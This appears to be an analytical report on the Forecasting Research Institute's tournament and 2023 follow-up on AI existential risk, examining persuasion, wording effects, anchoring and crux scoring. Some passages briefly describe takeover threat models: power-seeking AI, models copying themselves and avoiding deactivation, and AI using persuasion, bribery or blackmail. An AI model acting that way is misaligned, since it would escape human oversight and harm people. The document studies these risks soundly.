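Superforecasters made up 53% of the participants at the start and 65% of those who finished. On most questions they supplied more than 55% of the forecasts, and sometimes far more. One superforecaster suspected that being outnumbered put mild peer pressure on the AI specialists, who could see that most of their teammates gave much lower probabilities. He also guessed that superforecasters were more persuasive because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

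The final medians are consistent with some pressure, since the specialists' fell much further than the superforecasters'. The biology expert's account also shows how a majority can grow, because he had little to contribute on AI and so went along with everyone else's predictions on those questions. FRI excluded people like him from the AI specialists' median, but an AI specialist on his team would have seen one more low forecast.

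The experts on existential risk in general were also outnumbered, but they showed no consistent movement towards the majority, which is evidence against strong pressure to conform. More importantly, conformity would have brought the groups closer together, so it can't explain why a large gap remained, though it may help to explain why the AI specialists' median fell. If some specialists lowered their forecasts only to fit in, the groups disagreed more at the end than the published forecasts show.

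The Delphi method is a standard way for forecasting researchers to limit such pressure. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used three such rounds with 272 AI experts, and say the method reduces the influence of conformity and status. The XPT borrowed from Delphi but let participants see one another's forecasts earlier than usual, and did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage.

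In passages of the 2025 journal paper quoted by *Deep Analysis*, FRI's researchers concede that this choice "may have been a mistake". They reason that people revise their opinions more easily in private, where they have no public position to defend and no fear of looking weak or confused. But one participant complained that the teams were too anonymous to be engaging. These complaints can both be right, because teammates learn little about a person from a username but can still see everything that person has argued under it. The XPT may therefore have had some of the disadvantages of both anonymity and publicity.

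### The outside evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert reviews of research, commissioned two anonymous reviews of FRI's 2023 working paper. It published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July 2024 and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 1 August 2024. It later asked Claude to compare the reviewers' criticisms with the changes in the journal version, and the result was *Deep Analysis*.

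According to that comparison, the evaluators questioned whether FRI had chosen its experts reasonably and had considered the bias that dropout can cause. They also criticised the lack of training for participants, which would have put the experts at a disadvantage because the superforecasters had years of practice with probabilities and many experts had none.

The evaluators' statistical complaints bear directly on whether anyone was persuaded. They said FRI had performed no formal statistical inference, had not estimated how far participants' forecasts depended on one another, and had published confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty. Dependence matters because teammates who read the same comments tend to make the same mistakes. For estimating an average, n people in teams of size m are worth only

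n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people, where ρ is the correlation between teammates' forecasts. With 111 people in teams of 12 and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is about 35. A shift that looks significant among 111 independent forecasters could easily be chance among 35, which is why Karger was cautious about the experts' fall from 6% to 3%.

Claude found that the journal version added a discussion of Delphi methods and a formal statement on sharing the data, but no analysis of bias from dropout. It also described dropout in less detail than the working paper. The criticism about dropout is therefore still open, and it matters most for judging how much people changed their minds.

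### What FRI would change

FRI recalls in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) that it expected argument to lead forecasters to take account of one another's views and eventually settle on similar probabilities. It wanted to know whether they failed to do so only because of the method. It also listed recruiting and retaining busy professionals among the practical lessons of the first tournament.

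Morris describes a much stricter form of debate. Before anyone may rebut an argument, they must show that they fully understand it, for instance by passing an "ideological Turing test", in which a person states an opponent's case so well that others can't tell it from the opponent's own. The opponent must then show the same understanding of the rebuttal before answering. Both sides also agree in advance which events in the next few years would change their estimates of existential risk, and spend their time looking for such events.

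These rules would make the effort explanation much easier to test. The XPT's organisers could count comments but could not tell whether a silent participant had understood an argument and rejected it or had never read it. If people who pass the test still disagree, the reason can't be that they failed to understand the other side's case. The agreed events would also be more useful than the original short-run questions, on which the two sides had mostly made similar forecasts.

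In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says he would ask fewer questions or hold a tournament on a single topic, give debates more structure, and recruit experts from a defined population. He imagines starting with about 2,000 people chosen by a stated rule, inviting a sample of them, and reporting how those who accepted compare with the rest. The researcher Katja Grace does something similar by inviting people who have published computer science papers to answer her surveys. Her respondents are still volunteers, but readers know which group they came from.

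For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI replaced the long tournament with a survey of about 100 experts, perhaps to be followed by a second. Karger reasons that if people hardly change their forecasts in four months, researchers may as well collect only the initial forecasts and avoid dropout. This is a sensible way to find out what experts think, but it can't show whether they would change their minds after hearing a good argument against their views.

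## Whether wording and very small probabilities explain the result

Two people can share a belief and still put different numbers on it. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both think extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely, but the expert writes 3% and the superforecaster writes 0.4%. The tournament would record a nearly eightfold disagreement, and no argument about AI would remove it because they already agree about AI. A survey of the public gave FRI some reason to take this possibility seriously.

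### The public survey

FRI recruited several hundred people through the survey site Prolific and asked them about the same risks it had asked the tournament's participants about. When the Prolific respondents answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez, in the interview she published with Harris, that his first thought was that FRI could have just asked random people on the internet.

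FRI then gave the same people a new set of eight or ten examples, which included very rare events and their true probabilities, and this time had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimates of extinction risk fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the first answers. The first median for AI was slightly higher than the chance of throwing six heads in a row. The new one was less than a third of an American's annual risk of dying in an earthquake, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put at 1 in 9 million.

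FRI changed the answer format and the examples together, so nobody can tell which change caused the fall. Separating their effects would require four versions of the question, but FRI has results for only two. The table gives the medians for extinction from any cause.

| | First set of examples | Second set, with very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | No data |
| "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 15 million |

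Because the same people answered twice, they may also have taken the second question as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format alone would produce the difference, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. To this reader, 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of extinction risk, while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed an experiment to test the missing combinations of format and examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning (0.0003%) or a random newborn becoming US president (0.00001%). The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) or a person eventually dying in a car accident (1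 in 100).

FRI's follow-up supports the second reader. When FRI removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Someone who picks the bottom of any list is saying that extinction is less likely than the other events FRI chose to list, not estimating its probability at 1 in 30 million.

Answers in percentages are not very stable either. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median estimate of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, over seven times FRI's figure. The most common answer, however, was about 1%.

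### Whether experts and superforecasters are as suggestible

When Karger described the experiment in 2024, FRI had not repeated it with experts or superforecasters. The FRI employee who commented on the announcement expected both groups to be less suggestible than the public, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on them could be smaller and still be large, because the public's answers had moved by almost six orders of magnitude. This reader imagined that switching to odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. For AI extinction by 2100, that would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 0.00038% and the experts' 3% into 0.0003%, making the experts the less worried group.

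Wording could therefore explain the entire gap in principle, but only if it affected the experts far more than the superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question in the same format. If the percentage format had inflated everyone's estimates a thousandfold, the medians without that inflation would be 0.003% and 0.00038%, and the experts' would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap would shrink from 2.62 percentage points to 0.0026.

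The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the AI experts' was 1 in 5,000. Both groups could evidently give probabilities far below 1% when they meant to, which suggests that answering in percentages did not keep their forecasts high. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

The background material on AI also gave participants seven earlier estimates by other people: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. This list could have encouraged anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

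The 10% was Toby Ord's. He thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within a century, and about one chance in five that humanity would then lose control of its future. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached about 5% in 2021 by splitting the danger into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

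1. Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically at an advanced level becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
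6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen above 10%.

One critic suspected that the list had raised the experts' estimates, since their median for AI extinction ended up near 5%. The first-stage median of 6% fits this suspicion better than the final 3%, which the experts reached with the same list still available. The superforecasters had also read the list, yet they started at 0.5%. The critic explained this by saying that superforecasters resist anchors better, and may have noticed that most of the estimates came from people connected with effective altruism, who might share a bias. That is possible, but many of the AI specialists must have known Ord's and Carlsmith's figures for years. If those figures shaped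 their views, they probably did so long before the tournament, and removing the list would have changed little.

A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected the opposite, that many people had taken Ord and Carlsmith as the extreme "doomer" position and were reluctant to go higher. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the top quarter of AI experts gave 12% or more, above every figure on the list. Capping estimates at 10% would also have barely changed the experts' median of 3%, because the capped estimates would still have been above it. Of the two kinds of anchoring, only the kind that raised experts' low estimates could have widened the gap between the medians.

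Carlsmith's method may have mattered more than his number. One participant recalled that about an eighth of the group had copied his chain of steps and filled in their own probabilities. This participant thought that long chains tend to produce answers near 5% whatever the truth is, because people who can't picture a step clearly choose probabilities closer to 50%. The arithmetic partly supports this, since six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6% and six at 60% multiply to 4.7%.

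The same arithmetic could also explain the gap as a real disagreement. Six steps at 40% each multiply to 0.41%, and six at 56% each multiply to 3.1%, very close to the superforecasters' and experts' medians. Two people who differ only moderately on each step can therefore differ almost eightfold on the total. If an argument completely settled one step, they would still be more than fivefold apart, so they might learn a good deal from each other with little effect on the total.

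### What counted as extinction

Ord and Carlsmith were estimating something broader than the tournament's questions covered. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power, which billions of people might survive. The XPT counted such an outcome as neither extinction nor catastrophe, probably because deaths are easier to count than lost control. A participant who expected AI to take over but keep most people alive therefore had to enter a low number, and looked like a sceptic. Anyone who used Carlsmith's 5% to answer the extinction question overstated the chance that everyone would die. The tournament didn't measure how far apart the groups were on loss of control, which FRI asked about only in its 2023 follow-up.

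Forecasters may also have misjudged how extreme the extinction threshold was. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, pointed out that going from 8 billion people to 5,000 means losing 99.99994% of humanity. He guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors. He suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss, and splitting the extinction question into smaller ones that forecasters could work on one at a time.

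If experts took extinction to mean the collapse of civilisation while superforecasters considered whether anyone would survive, the definition would have made the experts look more worried than they were. The catastrophe forecasts give a rough limit on this effect, because forecasters could answer that question without deciding whether people would survive in remote places such as the Sahara. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100 and 7.9 times for extinction by the same date. The gap was therefore about 1.4 times as wide for extinction, and at least some of that difference came from the teams' genuine dispute about remote populations.

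### Why forecasts below 1% are hard to get and to check

Morris describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Researchers can only learn what people believe by asking them, which may change their answers.

Even people used to making decisions about risk can give surprising probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, and put the chance of disaster at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

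Comparisons with familiar risks may help people estimate very small probabilities. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that deadly allergies are probably more common than lightning deaths and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison led her to a higher and more accurate estimate. In the public survey, comparisons lowered the estimates, and nobody knows whether that made them more accurate. Karger acknowledged that one person's success with one question is only an illustration.

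He was more hopeful about a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, which tests different ways of asking for low and middling probabilities on questions with known answers. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger wants to move gradually from these questions to harder ones. A forecaster might first estimate the chance of death by lightning this year, and then the chance fifty years from now, when past frequencies will be less reliable.

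FRI also planned to test whether its best forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they can estimate such probabilities correctly in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. Stan Pinsent, another reader of the post, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a precise figure. He also wanted forecasters to see what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from biological threats at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics make up four-fifths of the biological danger, and may want to revise those estimates.

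Track records are a poor guide to who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but to be 95% sure of detecting this from the scores, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

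The evaluator needs so many forecasts because G's habit affects few events and worsens the score only slightly on each. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events are unlikely enough for the habit to matter, and on those it worsens G's expected Brier score by about ε². Averaged over all events, the loss is about ε³, or one millionth. Chance variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the evaluator needs roughly 1/ε⁶ of them. Under the logarithmic rule, the average loss is about ε², so the evaluator needs roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts.

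This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because an evaluator could ask every forecaster the same questions and include only rare events. Suppose F and G both forecast the same 1,000 events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five of the events should happen, while G's forecasts imply ten, a difference usually large enough to expose the habit. Researchers could test in this way whether someone confuses 0.4% with 3%, but telling 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of questions. A forecaster who passed would have shown skill with ordinary kinds of rare events, which may not extend to human extinction.

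### Whether governments should use such estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate accident risk from similar drivers, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- **A reliable model.** Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.
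- **Personal judgement.** This requires trust in the forecaster, and a record of predicting elections gives little reason for trust about extinction.

They regard the XPT as the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, and use it as their main evidence. An expert at the 75th percentile gave at least a hundred times the probability given by a superforecaster at the 25th. In the rationales, they found the same kind of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer. They also worry that participants in future tournaments who are paid to predict one another could start from the XPT's published medians, and that the estimates might then converge without any new evidence.

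Critics of basing policy on these forecasts object partly on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 3% isn't such a reason. This matters most for burdensome measures, such as banning the open release of AI models. The critics prefer policies that would do some good even if the danger is negligible.

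One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse, as the essay maintains. The reader accepted that policies should have to help if the risk is tiny, but asked why they should not also have to help if it is large.

Karger replies that officials already rely on unstated beliefs about the risk. He recommends running a policy calculation twice, once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the conclusion is the same, the dispute between the two groups doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the official learns that the case for the policy depends on something nobody knows. The second result is fairly common. Matt Clancy, an economist who studied whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh its dangers, got very different results depending on whether he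 used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'.

This is a good defence of publishing the numbers, but anyone who makes it accepts much of the criticism, because they are using the numbers as a range to test and not as a measurement of the danger. The public survey suggests that even the range from 0.3% to 3% may be too narrow. Morris proposes asking forecasters how likely a disaster is if governments adopt a particular policy, and how likely it is if they do not. The difference would be more useful to an official than either number. It would also help readers interpret low forecasts. A superforecaster might enter 0.4% because she expects governments to act, but think a disaster much more likely if they did nothing.

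### How much of the gap wording could explain

The relative gap on AI extinction was widest where the probabilities were smallest, at 200-fold for 2030 and about eightfold for 2100. Different ways of handling tiny numbers would produce this pattern, but so would different expectations about timing. Trouble with tiny numbers is a less plausible explanation for the gap on AI catastrophe by 2100. Those forecasts, 12% and 2.13%, are closer to the range in which forecasters have had practice, and they still differ by a factor of 5.6. Wording and unfamiliar numbers may account for much of the 200-fold ratio and perhaps a modest part of the eightfold one. If both groups' estimates are far too high, they could also account for nearly all of the gap in percentage points, but an error shared by both groups would not explain why they disagree.

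If forecasters chose their numbers loosely, some persuasion could also have gone unrecorded. A superforecaster who comes to think an AI takeover twice as likely as before may still call it "very unlikely" and leave the forecast at 0.4%. But participants did adjust small numbers during the tournament. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction fell by about a quarter and the experts' by half, and a habit of leaving small numbers alone would have prevented those changes too.

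The teams' written arguments are better evidence of real disagreement than any of the percentages. Forecasters with high and low estimates explicitly disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive this century, whether its makers could control it, and whether people would notice the danger in time to stop it. If the groups had merely attached different numbers to the same belief, their reasons should have been similar.

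## The 2023 follow-up that searched for the causes of disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds and show that they can describe each other's views fairly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

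The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might expect different things to happen over a much longer period. Or they might have different worldviews, which would divide them on other subjects too.

### Participants and format

FRI formed a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for it. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the members of the concerned group, several of whom also had strong public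 records of short-range forecasting.

The new format dealt with many of the complaints about the XPT. Participants worked on one subject instead of dozens of questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative.

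FRI gave the sceptics extra work, asking them to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on the consequences of advanced AI. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Thirty-one hours is less than the XPT's minimum, but participants in the follow-up spent all their time on AI.

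The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

### Who changed their estimates, and why

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median fell from 333 times the sceptical group's to 208 times.

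Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 in March, and the public and governments had begun to take AI more seriously than these participants expected. One lowered an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

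Of the other three, one cited learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. Another lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The definition did not count those futures, so this person had not necessarily become less afraid of AI. The third gave no explanation.

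With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest estimate. The same person held that position in the concerned group before and after the study, and moved from 25% to 20% because people had reacted to the risk more seriously than expected. If that person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would not have changed.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One raised their estimate after discussing how an AI might seek power, then lowered it again because new regulation seemed likely to slow the technology. Another raised theirs because most people's estimates were higher. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose slightly. Some sceptics were responding to arguments, but the group did not move consistently towards the concerned position.

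### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned participants thought that alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) was technically difficult and that competition would make developers careless.

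The sceptics' account of the concerned participants' arguments was imperfect. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out a central argument, that survival itself requires many things to go right. The sceptics also attributed to them a precautionary argument, that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants mentioned this argument much less, presumably because they did not think the outcome was unlikely.

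Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. A few complained that their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without having thought through what would follow if it were true. Still, this is much better evidence than the XPT could provide. The XPT's critics had asked for live conversation, fewer questions and better advocates. The follow-up provided all three, and the sceptics' median moved by 0.02 percentage points.

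Several readers objected that FRI had picked the sceptics for being sceptical. Failing to persuade them is weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. FRI required sceptics to have an estimate below 1%, which was not very strict, since the XPT's median superforecaster had given 0.38%. But the 11 people FRI chose started at 0.10%, even though their question covered slightly more than extinction, so they were probably more sceptical than most of their colleagues.

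A domain expert from the sceptical group replied that the result was still informative, because people can start with a low estimate and raise it by a few points when closer study exposes gaps in their thinking, and that had not happened. The XPT's superforecasters, whom FRI had not selected for their views on AI, had not become more worried either. Together, these results make it unlikely that most superforecasters would join the concerned side after a few weeks of good discussion. They don't show how much someone with an estimate of 1% or 2% would have changed it.

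### How FRI scored a crux

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, they should be able to name events that would bring them together. FRI and the participants produced about 250 ideas for these events, or cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of four questions.

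For each crux, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. From these estimates, FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe each person's answers implied if the crux did not happen. It then measured the "value of information", which is how much one person expects to learn from finding out whether the crux happens, and the "value of discrimination", which is how much closer to agreement this should bring two people.

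Both depend on a standard way of comparing two probabilities, p and q:

K(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

With logarithms to base 10, this is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone should expect from switching from q to p, if p is correct. For a crux C and an existential catastrophe U,

value of information = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U))

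A crux scores well only if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would substantially change the person's estimate. An event that someone considers almost impossible has little value of information, even if it would greatly raise their estimate of the risk.

The crux that most reduced disagreement concerned METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The table shows two participants' answers under the aliases FRI gave them, Blake and Yael.

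| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For Yael, the crux's value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. The maximum for any question is 0.234, which she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so the crux gives her 1.35% of the maximum. Its value to Blake is about 4,000 times smaller, partly because Blake is already 99.8% sure and has little left to learn.

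To compare two people with estimates a and b, FRI added K in both directions:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

This combines the two ways of measuring disagreement, since it multiplies the gap in probability by the logarithm of the ratio of odds. The value of discrimination is

D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

where w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. FRI took the geometric mean of their odds, which for Blake and Yael gives 22.2%. Their disagreement is 0.493 now. It would be 0.696 if the evaluators find dangerous abilities and 0.401 if they do not, so its expected value is

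0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466

The crux should therefore reduce their disagreement by 0.026, or about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report a fall of 1.2 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives a fall of about 1.0 points.

### Why a shared forecast cannot close the gap

Suppose that two people give a crux the same probability, c. One currently puts the risk of catastrophe at a, and would put it at a₁ if the crux happened and a₀ if it did not. The other's estimates are b, b₁ and b₀. If both are consistent, each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible later ones:

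a = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

b = c × b₁ + (1 − c) × b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

The right-hand side is the average gap after they learn the answer, which equals their current gap. If one answer would bring them closer, the other must push them apart enough to cancel the expected benefit. If they would swap places after one of the answers, the average size of the gap would grow. The measure D has the same property, so no crux on which two people agree can have a positive value of discrimination.

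The gap between Blake and Yael is therefore expected to narrow only because they disagree about how likely the evaluators are to make the discovery. Yael gives it a 31.5% chance and should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake gives it 15%, so he should expect Yael's estimate to fall and the gap to shrink to 20.9 points. The 5% figure is a compromise between their forecasts, in which Yael is somewhat too pessimistic about the evaluations.

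One sceptic used the same reasoning to correct their own forecast. They began at 0.000001%, then estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this figure, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, and the sceptic finished the study at 0.0001%, a hundred times higher.

The rule also limits how much any crux can affect the sceptics. A person at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Low scores among the sceptics therefore result partly from arithmetic, and don't prove that the sceptics would ignore new evidence.

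### What the cruxes showed about short-term expectations

A more direct test is to compare the two groups' forecasts on the assumption that everyone knows the answer to a crux. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would put existential catastrophe at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. If they did not, the figures would be 0.10% and 22.8%. The gap is 24 points in the first case and 22.7 in the second, so different expectations about the evaluations explain very little of the disagreement.

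Measured in odds, the disagreement would narrow if evaluators found the abilities. The ratio of the concerned group's odds to the sceptics' would fall from 333 to about 33, because the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, compared with the concerned group's 25%. Most of the expected narrowing in percentage points comes from the opposite result, in which evaluators find no dangerous abilities for years and the concerned group slightly lowers its estimate.

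Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would benefit more from this crux than from any other that resolves by 2030. But some concerned participants disagreed about whether a discovery would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner or that testing worked well enough to catch it.

The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the XPT's superforecasters would put AI risk at 5% or more in 2030. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The expected effect of learning the answer to this second question was to widen the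 disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 10%.

Some often-debated questions hardly mattered. The median member of each group would learn nothing from hearing that the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Many participants thought that such growth could have causes other than AI and would not be very surprising.

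These results don't rule out a better crux that nobody thought of. FRI also did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, which could move them much further than any single event. And participants may not know what would change their minds. After concerned participants spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI causes two disasters of increasing size by 2030, their median probability of existential catastrophe rose to 37%, but after they spent an hour on it, the median fell to 17%, below where they started. They had also often expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but several then lowered them because politicians were paying attention.

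### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. At a participant's suggestion, it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the medians.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
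|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%, because the medians come from different people and need not be consistent. By either calculation, the groups agreed much more on whether AI would eventually do great harm than on whether it would do so this century.

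Part of this agreement comes from combining very different harms. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction on the list totalled less than 0.1%, and their medians for the two kinds of very low well-being totalled 6.5%. The concerned group's totals were 15.5% and 3%. The sceptics were mainly worried about people living badly, for instance under a government that uses AI to watch everyone, while the concerned group was mainly worried about everyone dying.

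Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

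The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and AI taking control. Even if AI could do more than 95% of mental tasks, many important ones might still need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical work is harder for machines than mental work, and an AI would need physical abilities to control resources. Society might also decide not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave that outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%. Concerned participants replied that an AI as capable as a person would quickly speed up AI research, and that it could use persuasion, bribery or blackmail to get people to act for it.

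In the survey after the XPT, experts still gave extinction six times the superforecasters' probability when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. In both that survey and the 2023 follow-up, people disagreed much more about the consequences of advanced AI than about whether it would arrive. FRI later said it wished it had asked when AI would become far more capable than people in every relevant area.

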